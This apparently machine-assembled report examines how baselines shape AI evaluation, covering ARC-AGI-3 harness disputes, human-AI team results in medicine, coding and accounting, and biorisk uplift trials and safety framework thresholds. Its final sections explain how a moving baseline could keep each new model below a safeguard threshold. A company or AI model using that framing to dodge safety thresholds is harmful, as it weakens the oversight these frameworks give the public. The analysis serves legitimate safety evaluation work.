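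In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standings in early December:

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 81.2% | Not given |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |

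Fable 5.2 scores 31 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon when both use the standard harness, but Gemini with its adapter scores 16 points higher than Fable without one. A ranking that mixed scores with and without adapters would therefore reflect the harnesses as much as the models.

### The case for a neutral harness

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how well a model handles a problem nobody prepared it for. If every company could supply its own harness, a high score might reflect the engineers' understanding of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report compares the official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. It argues that future AI systems with human-level generality will not need outside help designed for each new task.

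ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, so the result on tr87 suggests that the harness did carry over to at least one new game.

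A uniform harness can also suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, part of the argument in July was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the models' conditions were only nominally identical, much as "web access" can mean different things for a person and a model. Models trained to rely on retained reasoning will also lose more when a harness removes it.

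In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

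### The case for giving the model its memory

A person playing ls20 who suspects that a marker rotates the symbol still remembers that suspicion ten moves later. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and kept only a terse record, from which it repeatedly removed the oldest entries. The model therefore lost such a suspicion unless it had written it into a reply that was still in the record.

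The people in the San Francisco tests had no such handicap. The provider adapter allows a closer comparison with them because it restores something every human player had. It also passes several of the tests for whether a tool belongs to the reasoner: the model writes the reasoning itself, OpenAI trained it to work with that reasoning, and the settings are on in ChatGPT and Codex. The adapter score is also a better guide to how the product will behave.

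Comparing the standard harness to wiping a person's notes goes too far, however, because a model can choose notes to carry forward. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well with such notes. The standard score measures how well a model learns a game while managing a poor memory. That is reasonable to measure, but it is not what the people were doing.

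With the adapter, outsiders can't read the stored reasoning, so they have to trust the company's account of what the system keeps and does between moves. The standard harness doesn't entirely remove this problem, since ARC Prize concedes that models might use tools behind a company's interface.

### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Some harnesses do much more than restore memory. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one in which the model writes its understanding of a game as a program. They argue that prose notes are vague and deteriorate as the model summarises them, whereas a program makes predictions that a computer can check.

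The model first writes code that lists the objects on the board and defines what each action does to them. The harness then replays every move so far and reports any whose result the program predicts wrongly. Once the program fits the history, the model can set a goal and have the harness search inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches it, which uses no actions in the game. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. If they differ, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

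In one level of ls20, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue when it reaches a marker. The harness stops there. The model adds a rule for the marker, checks the new program against all the earlier moves, and plans again.

Zeng and colleagues ran the 25 public games with ARC Prize's basic harness, with the companies' coding harnesses, and with Schema. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, let a model keep notes in files and run code. With the basic harness, the scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%. The other results were:

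| | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort** | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort** | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Every configuration gained at least 25 points from an ordinary coding harness and at least 34 more from Schema. With Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

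The researchers tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The complete system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the check against past moves lowered it to 62.3%, and removing the search lowered it to 59.2%. Letting a plan continue after a wrong prediction lowered it the most, to 52.4%. In one of these runs, the model assumed that the refuelling stations in ls20 were reusable and carried on for 42 actions after the game first contradicted its program. Much of Schema's advantage therefore comes from noticing errors early, which also helped in the long chains of the Tower of Hanoi.

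Schema's 99.2% isn't directly comparable to Astra's 99.9%, because it comes from the public games, which are easier and which anyone building a harness can play first. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an earlier announcement by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 98.98%, but that score came from running Opus 4.8 first, repeating any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and keeping the higher score, whereas the human players had a single attempt.

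Some evidence that Schema is useful beyond these games comes from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 and 21, so Schema added less when the model reasoned more.

### General agents that play the games

NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and an agent called AVO. Its engineers had built AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, and it once worked on that task for seven days without stopping. AVO keeps its earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory. A supervisor component detects repeated failures and suggests a different approach. For ARC-AGI-3, the engineers connected the same agent to a new interface that supplied each board as text. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions.

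In its headline, NVIDIA compares this with a "30% model baseline", which is the score of 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and evaluation set-ups also differed. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the memory and the supervisor. The more interesting result is that an agent built for engineering work could play the games at all, since this makes it less likely that AVO's design contains a strategy for them.

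*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar test with simpler tools. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, gave Opus 5 a command line, file search and a log of every board. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games and scored 99.95%. The tools are general, but the part of the harness that records the boards and runs the planned moves builds on *PRO-LONG* (2026), which its designers tested on ARC-AGI-3. PRO-LONG keeps the full history in a file and lets the model search it with code, rather than showing the model only the latest part.

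Harnesses of this kind also work on smaller computers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that runs an open model without internet access. The model keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, as a careful person might in a notebook. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to a combination of many design and training choices, so it can't show how much the files contributed.

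### Which help keeps the human comparison fair?

These harnesses can help a model by restoring its memory of its own play, supplying general tools such as a code interpreter, or supplying knowledge of the task. The human scores from San Francisco are a fair reference only for the kinds of help that the players there also had.

| Help given to the model | What the human players had | Fair against their scores? |
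|---|---|---|
| **Its earlier reasoning, or a summary** | Their own memory | Yes |
| **An exact, searchable log of every board** | Memory, but no recording | Only if people can review their play |
| **A code interpreter** | No external tools | Only against people with a computer |
| **A method for discovering rules** | No advice on strategy | Only if people get the same advice |
| **Rules or solutions of particular games** | Nothing | No |

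A harness can give a model a more exact memory than people have. A person remembers the idea behind a move more easily than the exact position of every cell fifty moves ago, while a program can retrieve those positions perfectly. A summary that loses details is closer to human memory than a complete log.

A system with a code interpreter can be compared with people who can program and have a computer. Nobody appears to have run that test on ARC-AGI-3. The result could be quite different from the existing baseline, because a programmer could also write a simulation of the game and search it for short solutions. The time limit would then matter much more, since writing such a program might take longer than the 20 minutes players had for a whole game.

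Schema is hard to place in a single row. It contains no rules of any particular game, so the model has to discover them all. But it does tell the model to state a rule precisely, test it against everything seen so far, and stop when a prediction fails. The human players had to come up with their own method. A fair comparison would give people the same advice and use games that neither they nor the harness's designers had seen.

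A neutral harness can't exclude knowledge of the task already in the model's weights. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, which may have allowed it to train for the skills involved, though this doesn't show that it did. ARC Prize found a clearer sign of such knowledge on an earlier version of the benchmark, where Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in the puzzles to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games is not like a person who is new to them, even if its harness is empty.

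The line between model and harness also moves over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* report points out that outside researchers first got models to reason step by step by adding instructions around them, and OpenAI later trained the same behaviour into its model o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If companies build better memory into their models, the standard harness will no longer be able to remove it, and the gap between the two columns of scores will shrink.

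## What is the right baseline when people may use AI?

The people in the ARC-AGI-3 baseline had no AI to help them, and neither did most of the people in the other tests. Working without AI is becoming unusual in some jobs, so a baseline that bans AI represents fewer of the people in those jobs. In a trial by METR (2026), software developers had to do about half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because of this rule. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

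Allowing AI creates a different problem, because the baseline can then depend on the model being tested. Suppose a hospital compares a new model with doctors who may consult that same model. If the doctors copy all its answers, they get the same score as the model, whether it is right 60% of the time or 95%.

"Doctors with AI" means something different each year, so a baseline that allows AI needs a date and a list of permitted models. One solution is to let people use the AI they already have, but not the model under test. The comparison then shows whether that model does better than current practice.

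### Three questions with different answers

A study can ask whether the AI does better than the person, whether the person and the AI together (the pair) do better than the person alone, and whether the pair does better than the AI alone. The answers can be yes, yes and no. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 questions, and the person then sees the AI's answers and decides which to accept:

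| | Questions | Pair's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right alone** | 65 | 65 |
| **Only the AI right** | 25 | 15 |
| **Only the person right** | 5 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 84 |

The AI alone gets 90 right, the person alone gets 70, and the pair gets 84. The AI helps the person a great deal, but the person would have done better by accepting all its answers. The person avoided four of the AI's mistakes but rejected ten of its correct answers.

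Let a be the share of questions that only the AI gets right, and b the share that only the person gets right. If the person accepts right advice at rate r and rejects wrong advice at rate s, then

pair's score − AI's score = s × b − (1 − r) × a

In the example, this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 25, or −6 points. The person knows the right answer to only five of the ten questions the AI gets wrong. Even if they kept their own answer on all five, they could beat the AI only by accepting its answer on more than 80% of the 25 questions that only it got right. As an AI improves, b usually shrinks and a grows, so the person can correct fewer of its mistakes and has more chances to reject a correct answer. The formula leaves out discussion, which might lead the pair to an answer that neither found alone.

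An employer who must keep a person in the job, perhaps because the law requires it, needs to know whether that person does better with AI than without it. If the employer is instead deciding whether staff should review an AI's work, they need to know whether the staff and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

### Experiments from before 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper uses the term *augmentation* when the pair outperforms the person alone, and *synergy* when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

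They expressed the results in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, however, the results were:

| | Pair's advantage (g) |
|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.23 |
| **AI better than people** | −0.54 |
| **People better than AI** | +0.46 |
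| **Choosing between given options** | −0.27 |
| **Creating something, such as a text** | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One of the studies used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

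In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so the results provide little evidence about that arrangement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cautions that most of the experiments used software that sorts items into categories, not modern language models. The effect sizes are therefore mainly of historical interest.

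### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to 25 of 50 American doctors, chosen at random. All 50 could use their normal medical references and search engines. They had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored both their diagnoses and how they weighed the evidence. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined, whereas the doctors had not been trained to prompt it.

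*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised GPT-4 on the same cases. The AI analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from the scores of doctors using it.

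The AI's analysis also depended on who went first. When the doctor did, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI influenced by the doctor's diagnoses is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

Training may help too. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and recognising its errors. Those with GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources. GPT-4o alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, but doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, according to its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*.

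In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin diseases, saw the system's answers and citations, and could then change their own answers. Judging from the paper's figures, the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time.

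| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goh and colleagues, GPT-4** | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| **Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4** | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| **Pakistan trial, GPT-4o** | 43% | 71% | Above 71% |
| **Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout** | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5% |

The study by Chanda and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the invented example. Doctors kept a right answer despite wrong advice 31 times, and kept a wrong answer despite right advice 61 times. Citations made them more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. When doctors thought a citation supported the AI's answer, they accepted right advice 76.9% of the time, up from 34%, but rejected wrong advice 34.8% of the time, down from 92%.

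None of these trials used one of the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for doctors to catch, so to improve on it, they would have to reject good advice even less often.

Pooling independent opinions may work better than letting one doctor decide. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI models did better than either alone, because the people and the models made different kinds of errors.

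Written cases also leave out skills at which doctors may be better. The Decoder reports that experienced doctors outperformed a Google DeepMind system in simulated consultations, particularly at noticing critical warning signs and carrying out physical examinations.

### Software developers

METR's trials measured whether AI helps developers, but not whether developers with AI do better than AI alone. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in the first trial, in early 2025, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time.

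METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR considers the second trial very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, because the requirement to work without AI changed who took part and what they worked on. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required them to do without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimate.

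An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 20%. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high figure, so the estimate shows how much the missing tasks and developers could matter, not the actual speed-up. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from choosing only tasks they are willing to do without AI.

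### Newer models on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) looked for questions on which people could improve on GPT-5-mini. More than 420 online participants answered questions that tested knowledge, the reading of long texts, and the ability to detect deception. Their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. When a program chose between the two answers based on how confident the people and the model were, accuracy was 69.3%, only 0.4 points higher than the model alone.

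People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the program could not use that confidence to decide when to choose people's answers instead.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people who managed stock with a language model's recommendations scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people without it, whichever scored better. All three had advice from a conventional optimisation method, so the study compared people and AI with the same additional tool.

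*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human forecaster's predictions about new ventures with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve on the model alone. The forecaster and the model worked separately, so the study did not test whether discussing the ventures together would have helped.

### What happened in chess

Chess players call a person who plays with an engine a *centaur*. For roughly a decade, centaurs could do better than engines alone, until the humans' mistakes began to outweigh their contributions.

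A player with an engine still does far better than the same player without one. Only the comparison between the player with an engine and the engine alone has changed. A 40-move game also gives the player 40 chances to overrule the engine, and a single bad decision can lose the game.

The same could happen in other work as AI improves, but chess suits computers unusually well. The rules are fixed, the goal is clear, and the whole position is available to both the player and the engine. In other work, a doctor may notice something about a patient that is not in the notes, and a manager may know that a customer's written request is not what the customer needs.

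### Accountants and a perfect score

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an accounting study in which people could not have improved the AI's score. Mercor, the company that ran the study, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience, whom Barton calls junior. They worked without AI on four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company finalises its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

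| | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | About 37% | 100% |
| **Range of scores** | 0% to about 90% | 100% in all 20 attempts |
| **Time per attempt** | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| **Cost per scoring criterion met** | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Models overtook the accountants quickly. GPT-4o scored close to zero on the same tasks, but o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

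Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants. Barton explains that the models' perfect scores left no room to measure this, so the study compares AI alone with accountants who had no AI. Accountants with AI could still have scored well above the 37% that accountants got without it. But they could have got full marks by giving Claude the whole task and copying its table, so a higher score would mainly have shown that they were willing to hand over the work. They might not have handed it all over, since the doctors who had GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone.

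Twenty perfect attempts at four tasks do not prove that the model is completely reliable. If the attempts were independent, a system that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

Barton stresses that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable. The tasks mostly tested searching through files and following detailed instructions, which models do especially well. The task writers originally designed the tasks to make models fail, so they included realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, and overlooking a single number could lead to a very low score. They expected junior accountants to score only 30% and mid-level ones 55%.

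The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. The study did not test communicating with clients or working out which questions to ask, and Barton expects such skills to matter more as models take over structured work.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. TechInformed describes it as a marketplace that supplies experts for training and evaluating AI. The tasks were simplified versions of those in Mercor's benchmark. In July 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* listed a top score of only 71.5% on the full benchmark. Tasks as hard as those in the full benchmark could leave room to measure what an accountant adds to the model.

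Research on working accountants gives some idea of the help that Mercor could not measure. MIT Sloan reports that accountants using AI software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as communication and quality checks. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole difference. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants gain more from AI because they intervene when the system is uncertain, whereas junior staff are more likely to accept its output without question.

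### Testing the pair directly

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The evaluation's designers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so testing AI without people encourages developers to build systems that replace people. Testing people and AI together would also show whether a model is helpful and whether people can understand its output.

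The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the pair's performance as a function of two resources:

Y = f(K, L)

The score is Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computation or text the AI may use and L is the minutes of human time. A person alone scores f(0, L), and the AI alone scores f(K, 0). Suppose a model scores 80 by itself, 88 with ten minutes of a person's time and 90 with twenty. The first ten minutes add eight points and the next ten add two. An employer can use these gains to judge how much human time is worth paying for.

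*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the best model for doing a task may not be the best assistant. Models either did seven work tasks themselves or wrote advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the one that gave the most useful advice. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice at all. The "worker" was always a model, so the results might differ with people.

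*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with real problems from open-source software. Developers would work on these alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI asynchronously, for example by editing its finished draft. The AI would also work on them alone. Researchers would test the developers without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything. They would also record how often developers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, which would give the rates r and s in the formula above.

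Such tests are slower and more expensive than running a model by itself, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to keep testing models alone as an initial check. They would use simulated people while developing a system and test with real people mainly when it is close to release.

A more fundamental objection is that people may add nothing on well-specified tasks. In Mercor's scenarios, a person working with Claude could at best have matched Claude's perfect score. If people just accept the model's answers, a centaur evaluation ranks models the same way a test without people would, but costs much more. Learning that human time adds nothing to a particular task would still be useful, but researchers would not need to repeat the test for every new model.

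*CentaurEval* (2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks that people and AI can do better together than either can alone. The tasks involve too much repetitive or detailed work for people to do efficiently by hand, but they still need human judgement. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to measure how well people and models work together. They can't use it to estimate how often people improve on AI in ordinary work, because the designers chose tasks that require both. For that, they would have to randomly sample tasks from a real job, including those that the AI can already do perfectly.

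## How do people with tools serve as the reference in risk assessment?

Safety researchers test people and AI together to find out whether an AI gives someone a dangerous ability that they would otherwise lack. Many safety assessments therefore use people with ordinary tools as the reference and look for the AI's uplift, which is the ability it adds beyond those tools.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A novice has to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand.

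### Measuring uplift

The simplest uplift trial assigns people at random to two groups. One group has ordinary resources, such as the internet, and the other has the same resources and the model. Uplift is the difference between their success rates:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

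Suppose 8 of 40 people complete a task with the internet (20%), and 12 of 40 complete it with the internet and a model (30%). The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but in groups this small, luck could easily produce such a gap. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the difference, is

√(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.096

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference, here from −9 to +29 points. The trial can't rule out that the model slightly lowers people's success rate or that it more than doubles it.

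The next table assumes that the model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. The last column gives the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant difference, meaning that the interval excludes zero.

| People in each group | 95% interval if the trial measures 10 points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | −9 to +29 points | 18% |
| **100** | −2 to +22 points | 38% |
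| **400** | +4 to +16 points | 91% |

The smallest trial would miss the real effect more than four times out of five, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial is weak reassurance. The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful to a safety assessor, because it is the largest uplift consistent with the data.

Tasks that novices almost never complete require even larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

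### What the trials in biology found

The best-known early studies date from early 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams write plans in a simulated exercise, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave research questions to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and compared those who had only the internet with those who also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 improved the answers slightly at most.

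Both studies tested information and planning, not laboratory work, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Anwar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) called the research nascent and argued that assessing the danger requires a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much longer trial by the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned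 the groups. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The internet-only group, which served as the reference, therefore consisted of novices who could search for information but not ask experts for help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports completion rates of 5.2% with the models (4 of 77 people) and 6.6% with the internet alone (5 of 76). A confidence interval suited to such small counts puts the difference, models minus internet, between about −10 and +7 percentage points. At the upper end, the models would have about doubled the completion rate. A trial of this size would detect a doubling from 5% to 10% only about one time in five.

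Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend that was not statistically significant: the group with the models did better on 16 of 17 parts of the work. This is weaker evidence than 16 wins in 17 independent comparisons, because the same people did all the parts, and someone who did well on one probably did well on others. Another analysis of how far people got through each task suggested a modest benefit. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

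Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%. Those with language models had an accuracy of over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

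The uplift varied greatly between tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with the models and 0.167 without them. On long written answers about virology, the internet group scored 0.582 and the group with the models scored 0.534, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Computer-based tasks probably show more uplift partly because a person can submit the model's answer directly, while laboratory tasks also require the manual skill to carry it out. The two studies differed in other ways too, so their results don't isolate the effect of manual skill.

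Uplift in a trial also doesn't translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase in likelihood may be smaller partly because such outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents or from experts, and a trial with novices measures neither.

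### The baselines in current frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches one threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline excludes modern chatbots. For research on AI itself, OpenAI's baseline is the productivity of its own researchers in 2024.

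Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model meets the threshold for novel weapons if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons has no such date, and a model meets it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds.

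The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to giving people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice refers to significantly lower barriers for malicious actors. Neither specifies a year for the comparison.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It defines uplift studies as comparisons with a "status quo", such as an internet search, but leaves them out of its scope and refers evaluators to guidance from RAND.

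| | Who receives the help | Baseline | Fixed or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, known threats** | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| **Anthropic, novel weapons** | A well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| **Anthropic, known weapons** | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Open |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | People with low to medium resources | No year | Open |
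| **EU Code of Practice** | Malicious actors | Existing barriers, no year | Open |
| **International Network** | Any user | The status quo | Moving, if taken literally |

The two fixed dates can lead to different verdicts. Help that GPT-4 could already give in 2023 counts as uplift from a 2021 baseline but not from a 2023 one. In biology, the difference may be small, since OpenAI's early study found that GPT-4 gave people little help beyond what the internet already offered. The difference would matter more in programming, where GPT-4 was already useful.

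The intended user matters as much as the date. A trial with novices can't show whether a model could replace a leading specialist. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of such specialists, so nobody could recruit enough of them, or enough teams that need one, for a large randomised trial. Evidence on whether a model could replace one has to come from other tests and expert judgement.

### How a moving baseline hides growth

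If last year's models count as ordinary tools, each new model may seem to add very little. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points, and a new model comes out every year:

| | Novices' success rate | Added to the previous year's tools | Added to the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original tools** | 5% | – | – |
| **First model** | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
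| **Second model** | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| **Third model** | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| **Fourth model** | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |

The second model crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but no model ever crosses it if the baseline moves, even though novices become more than three times as likely to succeed.

Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies release equally capable models at about the same time, each can correctly say that its own model adds nothing to the other's, even though the two together may have added a great deal.

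Small increments are also much harder to detect. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fourth model's improvement over the third, compared with about 100 in each group to detect its improvement over the original tools. If the reference group already had last year's model, a trial as small as the existing ones would therefore usually find no significant uplift from a new one.

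### Fixed or current?

The case for a current baseline is strongest when a company is deciding whether to release a single model. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public, so withholding an equally capable one may prevent little harm. Comparing a new model with the tools of 2021 would attribute to it abilities that people would have without it.

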